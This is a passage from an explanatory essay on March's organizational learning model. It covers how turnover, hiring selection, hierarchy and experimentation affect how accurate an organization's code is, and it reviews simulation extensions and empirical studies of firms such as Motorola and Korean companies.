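With p1 and p2 at 0.5 and no turnover, the code's knowledge in March's model first rose to a moderate level, then fell to zero and wandered randomly around it. The decline began before everyone agreed, because the organization could no longer learn as fast as reality changed. The organization loses its variety of beliefs long before most of reality has changed. At a p1 of 0.5, if the code's position stays fixed, members give up 99.9% of their disagreements with it within ten periods, while only about one in six dimensions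 of reality differs from its starting value by then.

With a turnover rate of 0.1, the organization avoided this and kept a moderate level of code knowledge for as long as March ran the simulation. Newcomers don't know that anything has changed, and their beliefs are as random as everyone's were at the start. But when a dimension flips after everyone has agreed on it, all the veterans are wrong, while about a third of newcomers happen to be right. This benefit depends on newcomers not already thinking like the organization, and March warned that recruiting people closer to the code would make turnover much less useful.

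Turnover can't keep the code perfect, because turbulence does more damage the more accurate the code is. With p4 at 0.02, flips cost a code with 24 dimensions right and six wrong an average of 0.48 true beliefs per period and restore 0.12, a net loss of 0.36. For a code with 20 right and ten wrong, the net loss is 0.2. Newcomers also outscore a less accurate code more easily, so corrections become more frequent. The code's accuracy settles roughly where corrections offset the losses.

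Rodan's much larger gain from turnover in a changing world fits this account. Rodan's world changed much more slowly than March's. Each dimension had a 1% chance per period of being reset at random, and half of the resets left the value unchanged, so the chance of a flip was only 0.5%. Even so, organizations without turnover knew almost nothing after 200 periods. In a stable world, an organization without turnover at least keeps what it learned from its original members.

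How much turnover is best therefore depends on how quickly reality changes. Jo solved this for an organization with one member when p and q are both 0.5. These are the turnover rates at which the member is most likely to be right in the long run:

| Chance per step that reality flips | Best turnover rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 26% |

The best turnover rate rises with turbulence, but much less than proportionally. In a slowly changing world, it grows roughly with the square root of the flip rate, so it about doubles when the world changes four times as fast. Each extra newcomer is another chance to notice a change, but also another person who has not yet learned what the code has right. Even at the best turnover rate, the organization tends to know less when the world changes faster.

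The rates do not apply to larger organizations. At a turnover rate of 1%, an organization of 50 gets a newcomer every two periods. An organization with one member would need a rate of 50% to get newcomers as often, and half the time it would have no experienced member. This probably helps explain why Jo's best rates are so much higher than the 1% Rodan found in a stable world.

### Everyone wants tenure for themselves

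Turnover benefits the code more than the average member, and March saw a conflict of interest in this. Members who stay while others come and go gain the most. They have had time to learn the code, and newcomers keep improving it, or at least keep it up to date with reality.

Members' knowledge can differ considerably depending on how long they have been in the organization. If the code doesn't change, with p1 at 0.5 and a turnover rate of 0.1, the average member's net agreement is about 82% of the code's. A member who has been through five rounds of learning has reached about 97%, while a newcomer begins at zero. The turnover rate that produces the best code may therefore not give members the best knowledge, on average or individually.

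March expected members to respond by seeking tenure for themselves and restricting it for others. If they all get it, turnover stops. In a changing world, the code then becomes less accurate, and the tenured members eventually know no more than they would by chance. But the harm comes slowly, so a member who expects to leave within a few periods has little reason to care. As with slow learners, the organization depends on something that few members have an interest in providing, though here the burden falls on the people who have to leave.

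The conflict gets worse if long service also brings influence over the code. In another experiment, Rodan varied how often the organization chose its superior group by seniority (above-average length of service) instead of knowledge. In a stable world this did little harm as long as the organization still used knowledge some of the time, because longer-serving members generally knew more. In a changing world, learning declined steadily as reliance on seniority increased. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization could not learn even in a stable world. Newcomers could no longer join the superior group by outscoring the code, and by the time they had served long enough to qualify, they had usually given up the beliefs the code could have learned from.

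## How the choice of newcomers changes the result

In March's simulation, members leave at random and randomly chosen newcomers replace them. Real organizations select their recruits, usually with some idea of the kind of person they want. March warned that turnover would produce much less exploration if recruits were close to the code, but he did not simulate this.

### Hiring committees that favour people like themselves

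A 2012 extension of the model tested the warning by adding a hiring committee. As in March's model, members leave at random and the candidates to replace them have random beliefs. But a committee of three or seven members, picked at random from the organization, now votes on the candidates. Each committee member votes independently and prefers candidates whose beliefs resemble their own.

The extension compares three selection procedures:

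- The committee hires or rejects each candidate on the spot.
- The committee looks at 100 candidates and takes the closest match.
- The committee decides on a candidate, but then checks that person against other recent candidates and takes the most compatible of them.

It also compares three types of firm. In an explorative firm, members stay diverse and the organization builds knowledge slowly. In an exploitative firm, members conform quickly and the code's beliefs form early. The third type is in between. Including a version of each firm without a committee, there are 21 combinations, and the program ran each one 200 times in a changing world.

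Every procedure lowered code knowledge in every type of firm, by up to about 5% on average over the whole run. Choosing the closest match from 100 candidates lowered it most. March was right about the direction, although the loss was smaller than his warning might suggest. One reason may be that turnover was only 1% per period, a tenth of the rate in March's own runs with a changing reality. At that rate, a committee makes few hires and has few chances to do damage.

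The committees were also choosing from a random pool, which limits how similar a recruit can be. A random candidate agrees with the code on ten of the 30 dimensions on average. The best match among 100 candidates agrees on about 17 and still disagrees on about 13.

Committees in firms with strong socialization had to review many more candidates before finding an acceptable one. Their members think alike, so if one dislikes a candidate, the others probably will too. Committees could also deadlock, with each member voting only for the candidate most like themselves. The program therefore pressures committees to fill the post. Without that pressure, committees in the exploitative and in-between firms reviewed tens of thousands of candidates per position.

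A larger committee made hiring easier in explorative firms, where seven people have more varied tastes than three. In firms that stressed conformity, it made hiring slightly harder, because a candidate needed more votes from members who all wanted the same thing. This complicates the case for turnover, because fast-socializing organizations gain the most from newcomers who think differently, but their committees are the least willing to hire them.

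### Who applies and who leaves

March's random draw leaves out three filters. Organizations select among applicants, people decide whether to apply, and members who feel out of place may be the first to leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined all three in a 1987 presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes his attraction-selection-attrition account, in which organizations attract people who resemble their members, select the most similar applicants and then lose the misfits, so the people in each organization grow alike over time.

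According to *Selecting for Fit* (Billsberry, 2004), Schneider thought this dangerous and argued that such organizations become increasingly ingrown and resistant to change. March's organizations end up in a similar state because their members become alike by learning from the code. In Schneider's account, by contrast, nobody has to change their mind, because the people who would have disagreed never joined or have already left.

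The loss of misfits can do the same damage as fast socialization. In Jo's race between the code and a lone dissenter, the organization loses the truth if the dissenter converts to the code's belief, and just as surely if the dissenter resigns and the replacement doesn't know the truth either. If the dissenter converts with probability p and leaves with probability d per period, the chance of losing them in one way or the other is

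p + d − pd

and this takes the place of p in Jo's formula. Suppose the code's learning rate is 0.5 and the dissenter has a 20% chance of leaving in each period. With slow socialization (p of 0.1), the chance that the truth prevails falls from 91% to 78%. With p at 0.5, it falls only from 67% to about 63%, since the dissenter would probably have converted soon anyway. An organization that teaches its members slowly to preserve disagreement will therefore lose much of the benefit if the people who disagree don't stay.

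Most early tests of Schneider's account compared the staff of different organizations at a single point in time. This can show that organizations differ, but not that the people within each one are becoming more alike. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, used personality data from several points in time and separated the effects of the three filters. They found that members grew more alike, to varying degrees, and that selection contributed the most to this. Attraction contributed the most to the differences between organizations.

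Billsberry's own test of the selection step found much weaker effects. He compared the values of 412 applicants to nine British utility companies with the organization's values as its top managers saw them, the recruiting department's values as its staff saw them, and the personal values of employees. Applicants whose values resembled employees' personal values were more likely to succeed. Resemblance to the organization's values made no difference, and resemblance to the department's values slightly reduced an applicant's chances. All the effects were small, and they appeared only where applicants and selectors met face to face.

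If this holds more widely, recruiters select people who resemble their future colleagues rather than the code. The 2012 extension makes the same assumption, since its committee members compare candidates with themselves. Where everyone has already learned the code, resembling colleagues means resembling the code. Where socialization is slow, members still differ from the code and from one another, so a preference for similar people admits more variety. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) examines this preference in elite professional service firms, using 120 interviews with employers and observation of a hiring committee, and presents culture as one factor that sorts people into jobs.

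Even a weak preference could add up over many hires, which might reconcile Billsberry's small effects with the larger role Oh and colleagues give to selection. But the two studies also measured different things, values in Billsberry's and personality in Oh and colleagues'. Neither measured the true or false beliefs that members hold in March's model. A firm could hire only extraverts and still employ people who disagree about which products will sell. Evidence that an organization's members become alike in personality is therefore only indirect evidence that it loses the variety of beliefs the code learns from.

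The same caution applies to demographic diversity. Jackson and Chung note that psychological attributes correlate only weakly with demographic ones such as age and sex, so a firm can hire people from many backgrounds who all believe the same things. They also review evidence that diversity increases conflict and turnover and weakens cohesion, although it is associated with more innovation and better strategic decisions. March's model includes only the benefits, since two members can disagree on 20 of 30 dimensions without any effect on how well they work together.

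### Choosing newcomers for what they know

An organization might instead select people for accuracy. March wrote that the gains from turnover come from newcomers' diversity, not superior knowledge, but this follows partly from his choice to give newcomers random beliefs. With random beliefs, they could not know more on average than members who had learned a fairly accurate code.

To see what accuracy would add, take the settled organization from the previous section, which has 24 of the 30 dimensions right and a p1 of 0.5. It can fill a vacancy at random, choose the candidate out of 100 who agrees most with the code, or choose the one out of 100 who agrees most with reality. The best of 100 random candidates scores about 16.7 out of 30 on whichever standard the organization uses. If those matches are spread evenly over the dimensions, the three recruits compare as follows:

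| | Random recruit | Closest to the code | Closest to reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs on arrival (of 30) | 10 | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| True beliefs that the code lacks (of 6) | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance of outscoring the code after four rounds of learning | 4.5% | about 4% | about 10% |

The recruit whose beliefs are closest to the code knows more than a random recruit, because the code is mostly right. But this recruit also shares more of the code's errors, and so brings a third fewer of the true beliefs the code lacks. These two effects nearly cancel out after four rounds, because a recruit who already agrees with most of the code has less to learn before they can improve it. This may be another reason the simulated committees did only moderate harm.

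The recruit closest to reality is better on every count, and more than twice as likely as a random recruit to outscore the code. Even this recruit arrives knowing much less than the veterans, so March is still right that recruits know less than the people they replace. But what recruits know still matters, because the code can gain only from true beliefs that it lacks, and a more accurate recruit holds more of them. A recruit who is merely different may hold unusual beliefs that are false.

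Accurate candidates are hard to recognize. A committee that marks candidates' answers against its own beliefs will hire the person whose beliefs are closest to the code. It may even see its choices as proof of good judgement, because the people it hires do know more than the average applicant. To find the person whose beliefs are closest to reality, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the code, such as the candidate's results elsewhere.

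Pham, Rios and Workiewicz (2026), in *When do firms learn by hiring?*, simulated firms that hire to gain new knowledge and found that what a firm already knows affects how well it learns from the people it hires. They distinguish a firm's internal fit, which is how well its practices support one another, from its external fit, which is how well those practices suit its environment. Firms with lower internal fit absorbed new knowledge faster, even when they started with the same external fit. When a firm's practices support one another closely, employees find it harder to abandon any of them and keep pulling the firm back to the old approach.

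Esade, the business school where Pham works, describes this as a tug of war between long-standing and new employees in its account of the research, *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*. The firm's official approach may stay the same for some time while employees gradually unlearn it, then change suddenly. As a firm improves, it also meets fewer candidates who know more than it does, just as a more accurate code in March's model is harder to outscore.

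Hiring many knowledgeable people can backfire too. Pham and colleagues found that in complex environments, struggling firms that hired aggressively could learn less effectively because their recruits gave conflicting advice. This can't happen in the same way in March's model, where a true belief on one dimension is worth the same whatever the organization believes about the others. In a real company, two sales directors from different competitors may each have a method that works, but combining half of each may not work. Accuracy then depends partly on the whole set of practices, so the company can't improve simply by collecting true beliefs one at a time. The simulation leaves out incentives and power, which could ease or worsen such conflicts.

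### Who gets to influence the code

Even a well-chosen newcomer affects the code only by joining the superior group, which Rodan calls the policy-making elite. Rodan tested three changes to how the organization picks this group. The first used seniority. Seniority is a tolerable guide to knowledge in a stable world but a poor one in a changing world, where long-serving members may have spent longer learning things that are no longer true. In a 1985 survey that Rodan cites, almost three-quarters of managers said they considered length of service when deciding on promotions.

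The second experiment varied how much weight the organization gave to past performance. In a stable world, giving it a little weight did only mild harm. But when past results counted as much as present ones, the organization learned nothing. The faster reality changed, the more harm it did to rely on long track records. Someone who was right about the world 50 periods ago may have a better overall record than a newcomer who is right about it now, even though only the newcomer can correct the code.

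This result depends on the model's perfect scoring. A member's score in a single period shows exactly how much they know, so there is little reason to look further back. In a real firm, one good year may be luck, and a longer record helps separate luck from skill. Rodan acknowledges that managers would have to promote people on what looks like too little information, and that people would often move in and out of senior positions. The case for discounting old results is therefore strongest where the world changes quickly and recent results reliably show what someone knows.

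Rodan's third experiment varied the score that members needed to join the elite. In a stable world, the best threshold was just below the code's score, and moving it far in either direction reduced learning. In a changing world, the best threshold was slightly above the code's score. Lowering it to the code's level or below caused learning to collapse, which Rodan had not expected.

March's voting rule suggests why. Members who have learned the code completely score the same as the code. A strict threshold excludes them, but a threshold that admits them can let them outvote the few members who know better, so the code stays the same while reality changes.

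But a strict threshold can also exclude people the organization needs. In the settled organization, a randomly recruited newcomer who outscores the code usually does so by a single belief. If joining the elite required a lead of two beliefs, the newcomer's chance of qualifying after four rounds of learning would drop from 4.5% to about 0.2%. Rodan also found that learning declined when the threshold rose much above the code's score, but in a changing world this decline was gentler than the collapse when the threshold was too low. An organization unsure where to set the threshold therefore does better to set it slightly too high than slightly too low.

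## Replications, extensions and criticisms of the model

Newcomers improve the code in March's model because existing members gradually stop disagreeing and the organization has no other source of disagreement. Several assumptions contribute to this: members learn only from the code, they all have the same access to it, and they never try anything new. The code can also hold everything worth knowing, so it keeps what people contributed before they left. Later researchers changed each of these assumptions, and some rebuilt the model to check whether March's program does what his paper describes.

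### Learning from colleagues

In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Miller, Zhao and Calantone (2006) let members learn directly from one another. Each member has a location, so some colleagues are close and others distant. Part of what members know is tacit, meaning nobody can write it down and the code cannot contain it.

Members in this model learn from their neighbours first and search more widely only when they can learn nothing more from them. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, a master's thesis that builds on this work, Walker (2018) reports that unrestricted search made members so alike that learning from the code became obsolete. Chanda and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the code already carries knowledge between distant members and makes distant search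 redundant. The code and long-distance contacts seem to have much the same effect, so an organization with either one can lose its variety quickly.

Direct learning should therefore change the effects of turnover in much the same way as a higher socialization rate does. Veterans become alike sooner, which makes newcomers more valuable, but newcomers also give up their own beliefs sooner.

Turnover does more harm when knowledge is tacit. A salesperson's feel for when a customer is about to walk away leaves with the salesperson unless a colleague has picked it up. At a turnover rate of 0.1, only 12% of the original members remain after 20 periods, so members have to keep passing on their tacit knowledge to preserve it. Miller and colleagues also considered turnover and conclude that their results both extend and qualify March's.

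Walker simulated 140 people who learned from better-informed colleagues and, in some runs, from a code that could hold only half of the 100 dimensions. Reality kept changing, and turnover was 10% per period. Adding a code updated every period generally lowered members' average knowledge, despite a steady supply of newcomers. Walker suggests that colleagues and the code reinforced the same opinions.

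Part of this harm may come from how Walker's program chooses which members the code learns from. The program scores members on all 100 dimensions but scores the code on only the 50 it can hold. A member can therefore outscore the code while being right about fewer of those 50 than the code is. The effect may resemble that of the lax entry threshold that made learning collapse in Rodan's model of a changing world.

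### Groups that keep their distance

In 2010 Fang, Lee and Schilling removed the code and divided the organization into small groups, whose members learned mainly from one another. As Walker describes their results, the organization's final knowledge was highest when about a tenth of the ties within groups were replaced by ties to other groups. With fewer outside ties, correct beliefs rarely spread from one group to the others, and with more, everyone converged on the same beliefs too early.

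Walker found the same pattern in runs with 10% turnover and a changing reality. Loosely connected groups did much better than isolated ones but only slightly better than tightly connected ones. Most of the gain therefore came from having some contact between groups, and too much contact did little harm.

The pattern also depends on whom people copy. In these models, people adopt the majority view among their better-informed contacts. Walker reports that if they copy only their best-informed contact, the result tends to reverse, and organizations do best with very little or very much contact between groups. Since people in real firms may well copy a star performer, the case for semi-isolated groups is weaker than the original result suggests.

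Semi-isolated groups, like slow learners, preserve existing disagreement, but unlike newcomers they cannot restore it once every group agrees. They can therefore replace slow socialization more easily than they can replace turnover.

### Layers of management

March's organization is flat. Bray and Prietula built hierarchies of two to five tiers in which each manager acts as the code for their subordinates. Subordinates learn from their manager at rate p1, and the manager learns from the best-informed subordinate at rate p2. The people at the bottom start with random beliefs, and the managers start with none. Each organization has between 121 and 156 people, so those with more tiers have fewer subordinates per manager.

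They compared a "top-down" organization (p1 of 0.5, p2 of 0.1) with a "bottom-up" one (p1 of 0.1, p2 of 0.5). Each dimension of reality had a 2% chance of flipping per period. After 200 periods, members were right on the following share of dimensions on average:

| Tiers | Top-down, no turnover | Top-down, 2% turnover | Bottom-up, no turnover | Bottom-up, 2% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 54% | 50% | 51% |
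| 3 | 33% | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| 4 | 15% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| 5 | 4% | 47% | 52% | 62% |

Turnover made no significant difference in the flat, two-tier organization but helped considerably in the taller ones. A manager with three direct reports probably stops hearing disagreement much sooner than one with 132.

Outdated opinions can't explain the 4% in the bottom row, because they are still right about half the time. Members who score 4% must have no opinion on most dimensions. The most likely cause is that people could copy their manager's lack of an opinion, which March's rules do not allow, so that having no opinion spread down from the top. If so, the 43-point gain from turnover comes mostly from newcomers bringing opinions back to an organization that had lost them. The bottom-up columns are better evidence, and in them the gain rises from about one point with two tiers to 11 with five.

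Bray and Prietula then ran 6,000 simulations with random settings and turnover between 0% and 4%. Each extra percentage point of turnover raised members' average knowledge by about two points. March had found that turnover lowers this average, but Bray and Prietula, like Rodan, used lower turnover rates and longer runs. They fitted a straight line, so their estimate cannot show the rate at which turnover becomes harmful.

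When they added a shared store of expert knowledge that everyone could learn from directly, the gain per point of turnover fell to about a quarter of a point. They argue that the store partly replaces turnover's benefits and keeps knowledge, right or wrong, after people leave. But the quarter-point average includes stores that pooled the views of much of the organization, experts or not. When the store drew on only the top 1% of people, turnover of 2% raised average knowledge in a four-tier bottom-up organization from 51% to 76%, compared with 51% to 60% without a store. A selective store probably helps because a newcomer's discovery can reach everyone at once instead of passing up through the tiers.

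### When experience leaves with people

People are easy to replace in March's model because each belief is true or false on its own, and the code can store it. *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (Carley, 1992) starts from the opposite assumptions. Its simulated organization faces a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for any one person to have all the information or understand it. Members base decisions on their own past experience. The organization's memory consists of what individuals remember and who advises whom.

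When members leave, their experience goes with them, and their replacements have to start from scratch. Carley compared teams and hierarchies and found that teams generally learn faster and better, but that high turnover affects hierarchies less. The difference is largest when the task cannot be split into separate parts.

Carley finds that hierarchies cope relatively well with turnover because they limit the damage when people leave. Bray and Prietula also find that hierarchies cope relatively well, but because a tall hierarchy in their model runs short of variety and so needs newcomers.

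The value of turnover therefore depends on the kind of knowledge an organization relies on. A firm can write a better refund rule into its manual and keep it after the person who suggested it leaves. It is much harder to write down how a surgical team coordinates during an emergency, and a newcomer with unusual ideas may make that team worse for some time. March's result applies best to knowledge that can be written down.

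### Experiments instead of newcomers

If newcomers are useful because they bring beliefs that veterans lack, veterans might supply such beliefs themselves by experimenting. Rodan added such experiments to March's model. In each one, a member sets one belief to 1 or −1 at random, without finding out whether the new value is true.

Take the settled organization from the earlier sections, where everyone is right on the same 24 dimensions and wrong on the other six. One experiment has these possible results:

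- It leaves the belief unchanged, with probability 50%.
- It turns a true belief into a false one, with probability 40%.
- It turns a false belief into a true one, with probability 10%. The member now has 25 dimensions right and outscores the code immediately.

Most experiments that change anything do harm, but only to a single belief, which the member can soon relearn from the code. A random newcomer arrives with 14 fewer true beliefs than the veteran they replace, and even after several rounds of learning has at best about a 4.5% chance of outscoring the code. Finding an error by experiment therefore loses much less knowledge than finding one by replacing a member.

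Too many experiments interfere with each other, though. If two members each discover a different truth in the same period, each still agrees with the code about the other's discovery, so their votes cancel out and the code learns neither.

Rodan compared these unrestricted experiments with two more cautious policies. One let members experiment only where the code had no position, and the other only where they had no opinion themselves. Both policies protect what people already know, but in a changing world only unrestricted experiments sustained learning. The cautious policies achieved nothing with fast socialization. With slow socialization, they reached a net agreement of about 0.12 at best, which means that roughly 56% of beliefs were right if members had an opinion on everything.

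The cautious policies fail because the errors that matter most are the ones everyone believes. In one set of runs with fast socialization and a stable reality, the rule against questioning the code allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments. Rodan suggests that organizations instead ask people to systematically rediscover things they think they already know.

As with turnover, slow socialization was no longer best once members experimented freely. Rodan's statistical estimates suggest that raising the rate of experimentation adds more than twice as much variety as raising turnover by the same amount, but directly reduces average individual knowledge by about 50% more.

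Walker tested whether experiments still help when an organization already has turnover. The simulated organization had no organizational code, and members learned from better-informed colleagues while reality changed. Experiments gave each belief a 1% chance of changing per period. Without turnover, experiments raised average knowledge at all but very low rates of learning from colleagues. With 10% turnover, they made almost no difference until the learning rate reached 0.5. Newcomers and experiments therefore seem to be partial substitutes, and an organization needs both only when its members quickly become alike.

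Walker concludes that experiments are preferable to turnover because they avoid the costs of recruiting and training. The simulations support this only in part. Walker tested only one rate of experimentation and one rate of turnover, and the turnover rate was ten times the one Rodan found best in a stable world. The only downside of experiments in the model is also the occasional loss of a true belief. Walker adds that real experiments would need to be low-risk and independent of one another, and that employees must feel safe enough to try things and share the results. The low-risk condition would rule out letting each nurse in a hospital try a different dose, for example.

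People who have learned the code well have little reason to question it through such random experiments, and would probably follow something like Rodan's cautious policies. Newcomers don't have to decide to doubt the code, because they have not learned it yet. The comparison of rates leaves out this advantage of turnover.

### Does March's program match his paper?

Chanda and Miller wrote their own version of the model from March's published description before they looked at his program. They recommend this order to anyone checking a simulation. Chanda explains that people who read the original program first tend to dismiss anything missing from the paper as a technical detail. If they build their own version first and its graphs don't match March's, they have to find out why.

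In March's case, the mismatch led Chanda and colleagues to the three undocumented features mentioned earlier. They concluded that all such features conflict with the paper's theoretical assumptions and should be removed, which they say made only minor differences to their own figures. Chanda states that March's theoretical findings in general became stronger without these features, but does not single out turnover. It therefore matters whether others have reproduced the turnover result without March's program.

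March's finding about turnover in a changing world has been reproduced independently. Bray and Prietula wrote a new program to test it, and so did Walker. In both programs, knowledge declined unless there was turnover. Walker used March's settings for the two learning rates and for turbulence. Rodan's check is less independent because Rodan had March's program.

The evidence that turnover helps is thinner for a stable world. Rodan's simulations support a benefit from low turnover there, and so do Jo's equations, which don't rely on a simulation but describe a much simpler organization. We can therefore be more confident that newcomers help an organization keep up with change than that they help it correct old mistakes.

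### Members who start out misinformed

Fast socialization does better than slow, the reverse of March's result, when members start out badly misinformed. Chanda and colleagues found that this reversal occurs when about 10% of the beliefs in March's original setup are replaced with false ones. The advantage of fast socialization also holds in a slowly changing world, but it disappears when reality changes quickly.

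This result is about socialization, but it raises the question of whether turnover would still help if newcomers were as misinformed as the founders.

Suppose the code has settled on ten right beliefs and 20 wrong ones, which is roughly what happens when most founders are fast learners and 15% of their beliefs have been replaced. About one in five newcomers from the same population would outscore this code on arrival. These newcomers would average 12 right beliefs and 11 wrong ones. A typical one would disagree with the code on about 12 dimensions and be right on eight of them, so the code would gain about two right beliefs for each one it lost.

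Turnover should therefore help a badly misinformed organization even if its recruits are no better informed than its founders were. The benefit shrinks as the code improves, because fewer newcomers then have beliefs more accurate than those in the code.

Chanda and colleagues also discuss a 2012 model by Posen and Levinthal that seems to contradict March on change. In it, a single decision-maker chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs and should exploit more when change is faster. Chanda and colleagues say the results differ because one person cannot draw on knowledge scattered among many. The argument for more turnover in a changing world depends on that scattered knowledge, so it does not apply to someone working alone.

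### March's own experiment at Irvine

From 1964 to 1969, March was the first dean of the School of Social Sciences at the University of California, Irvine, where he tried to build an organization that learns. Kavanagh (2013), in *Making, Breaking and Following Rules*, uses interviews with March and his colleagues to compare the school with the model.

The school hired about 45 academics between 1965 and 1968, nearly all of them young. March told Kavanagh that the main question was whether a candidate's ideas were interesting, not whether they resembled the school's own. The faculty looked much like the model's starting point of 50 people with random beliefs but, unlike the people in the model, never settled on a shared view. Some of the school's most influential work came from researchers who rejected the mathematical modelling it was meant to promote. Kavanagh objects that the model allows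 only gradual movement towards agreement and excludes such unintended results.

March also said that the school expected more failures than successes and meant to weed out the failures, but was less successful at that. The model, by contrast, ranks members without error, and Kavanagh argues that no one inside a real organization could identify experts so objectively.

This objection matters more for turnover than most of the changes described above. Most of newcomers' unusual beliefs are false, so the organization benefits only if it can tell roughly which people know more.

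*Effects of sticky reputation in organizational learning* (Alabyan, 2025) replaces the perfect ranking with one that can go out of date. Members who gain a reputation as experts keep it, along with extra influence on their colleagues, until the next re-evaluation, even if reality has changed. Promoting experts steadied learning only when their influence was well calibrated and well timed, and even moderate changes in reality did lasting damage. Under these rules, a newcomer who is right must wait to be recognized. But the departure of an expert with outdated beliefs could itself be a benefit, which March's model leaves out because its members have no reputations.

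Kavanagh's broader criticism is that the model helped create organizational learning rather than simply describe it. Simulating how an organization learns presupposes that organizations learn, and Kavanagh argues that this assumption came to look like a fact as thousands of researchers cited the paper. He also doubts that one can clearly separate an organization from an external reality that it does not shape.

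A 2010 model by Miller and Lin, which Kavanagh discusses, partly addresses that last point. Its members can change part of their environment if enough of them agree on how. In this model, March's trade-off between exploration and exploitation is a special case that arises when people learn from the best performers and cannot influence their surroundings. Turnover would probably look worse here than in March's model, because newcomers disrupt the agreement that members need in order to act.

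Rodan had already replied to the criticism that the model is too narrow and stylized by arguing that its value lies in its general insight about collective learning, whatever the details of the program. The extensions partly support this, since newcomers remain useful in hierarchies and in programs written from scratch. But the general mechanism still includes some way of recognizing who knows more, so Rodan's reply does not answer Kavanagh's objection about experts.

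The criticism that the model creates the subject it describes is less damaging to the turnover result, which can be restated as a claim about written rules and the people who change them, without assuming that organizations literally learn. If an airline revises its maintenance manual after hiring mechanics from elsewhere, its engineers can check whether the new version prevents more faults than the old one.

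## Evidence from firms, teams, online communities and science

March predicted that moderate turnover makes an organization's code, its official view of reality, more accurate if members learn the code quickly. To test this directly, researchers would have to measure how fast members adopt the code, how often they join and leave, and how well the code matches reality. Only turnover is easy to measure, so most studies look at outcomes that better knowledge ought to produce, such as patents, profits or software with fewer bugs.

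These outcomes also reflect costs that March's model leaves out. When people leave a shop, the others have to cover their shifts and train replacements, so profits may fall even if the newcomers have improved the shop's procedures. A fall in performance after turnover is therefore only weak evidence against the model, and a rise is good evidence for it only if researchers can trace the rise to beliefs the newcomers brought.

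### Departures and arrivals at Motorola

*Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* (Joseph, Rhee and Wilson, 2023) is the study closest to March's model, which it applies to the electronics company Motorola. The researchers used 24 years of company directories to count the people who joined and left, separately for the corporate staff and for the company's subunits. They used patents to identify when a subunit had combined ideas in a new way.

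Both arrivals and departures seemed to matter, but departures mattered more, and departures from the corporate staff mattered most. Joseph and colleagues conclude that new ideas from arrivals may be critical, but that the breaking up of habits by departures is more important. They also used internal corporate documents to track changes in the organizational code, and found different effects for technical and nontechnical staff and for people who came from inside and outside the company.

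March could not have found this, because his model uses a single turnover rate for both arrivals and departures. If the code improves, the simulation does not show whether the newcomer's arrival or the veteran's departure caused the improvement.

Under March's voting rule, departures alone can improve the code, but only while some of the remaining members disagree with it. Suppose the superior group has five members. Three share a false belief with the code and two hold the true one, so the majority agrees with the code and nothing changes. If two of the three leave, the two who hold the true belief outnumber the one who doesn't, and with p2 at 0.5 the code has an even chance of adopting the true belief in that period. Once everyone holds the same beliefs, shrinking from 50 people to 40 neither adds to nor reduces the organization's knowledge, and only newcomers can improve its code.

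The Motorola result therefore fits a company where staff still disagreed in useful ways, but established people kept others' ideas from being used. March's newcomers solve a different problem, which is that no one is left who disagrees.

Joseph and colleagues attribute the importance of corporate staff to the fact that they learned from the code more slowly than others and could update it more quickly. The slow learning fits a little awkwardly with March's account, in which slow learners are the people an organization should be sorry to lose. Possibly the technology was changing, in which case slow learners may be defending an older view rather than preserving a better one, and they do more damage if they also control the rules. Similarly, in Rodan's simulations, giving influence to long-serving members did the most harm when reality changed.

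All of this evidence comes from one company, Motorola, which did not choose at random who left. A reorganization might both remove corporate staff and bring together engineers from different units, which would produce new combinations of ideas whether or not the departures mattered. A patent on a new combination also doesn't show that the idea was right.

### Losing and hiring staff in Korean firms

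Departures look less favourable in a much larger sample. Ko and Choi (2023), in *Collective turnover and firm innovation*, followed 2,259 South Korean firms through surveys every two years. They measured turnover as the share of employees who left in a year. Two years later, managers reported whether the firm had introduced anything new or much improved in each of four areas: products, processes, marketing and organization. The firm's innovation score, from zero to four, was the number of areas in which it had done so.

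Firms with higher turnover innovated less, but the drop in innovation got smaller with each further increase in turnover. Estimated innovation was lowest at a turnover rate of 80% per year. The median firm lost only about 14% of its staff, and nearly all firms were below that point, where more turnover goes with less innovation.

In firms that did more to share knowledge, through up-to-date intranets, newsletters, bulletin boards and regular emails, innovation fell as turnover rose to 58%, then increased at higher rates. In firms that shared little, innovation kept falling as turnover rose. Ko and Choi argue that shared records limit what a firm loses when people leave and help it find new ways of working afterwards.

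This resembles the difference between a firm that relies on its code and one that relies on what individuals remember. But few firms lose 58% of their staff in a year, so the rising part of the curve is based on unusual cases. The more useful finding for an ordinary firm is that knowledge sharing was associated with more innovation, and that this association was stronger than the one between turnover and less innovation.

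Ko and Choi also measured hiring, by dividing the number of people a firm hired in a year by the number who left voluntarily. Firms that replaced more of their leavers innovated slightly more, with a one standard deviation increase in the replacement rate going with a 0.06 standard deviation increase in innovation. In the main regressions, this effect was no longer statistically significant once they took turnover into account, although it was in a supplementary model.

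The replacement rate is also partly a measure of growth. If 20 people leave a firm by choice and it hires 27, its replacement rate is 1.35, the sample average. But the firm may also have grown by seven people. Growing firms may both innovate more and hire more because they have money and customers.

Ko and Choi's estimates only weakly support their claim that high turnover can benefit innovation through replacement hiring. Firms with higher turnover tended to replace a smaller share of the people who left, so the estimated effect of turnover on innovation through hiring was negative at every turnover rate they examined, although slightly less so at high rates. Hiring may help innovation, but a firm can hire without losing people.

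Departures were associated with more innovation at Motorola and less in the Korean firms, but the two studies measured different things. A Korean firm could raise its innovation score by adopting a method its competitors had used for years, while the Motorola study looked for new combinations of ideas. The Korean study also doesn't distinguish between a head office losing a strategist and a hotel losing a receptionist.

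### Work that follows set procedures

Many firms need staff to do known tasks well more than they need new ideas. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied one such firm, a large retail chain, using 48 months of data from its US stores. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service.

Higher turnover did not harm performance in stores whose managers enforced the chain's standard procedures, but it did considerable harm where managers tolerated deviations. New employees can learn standard procedures from the manual, but if each employee handles deliveries in their own way, a replacement has to work out a method again.

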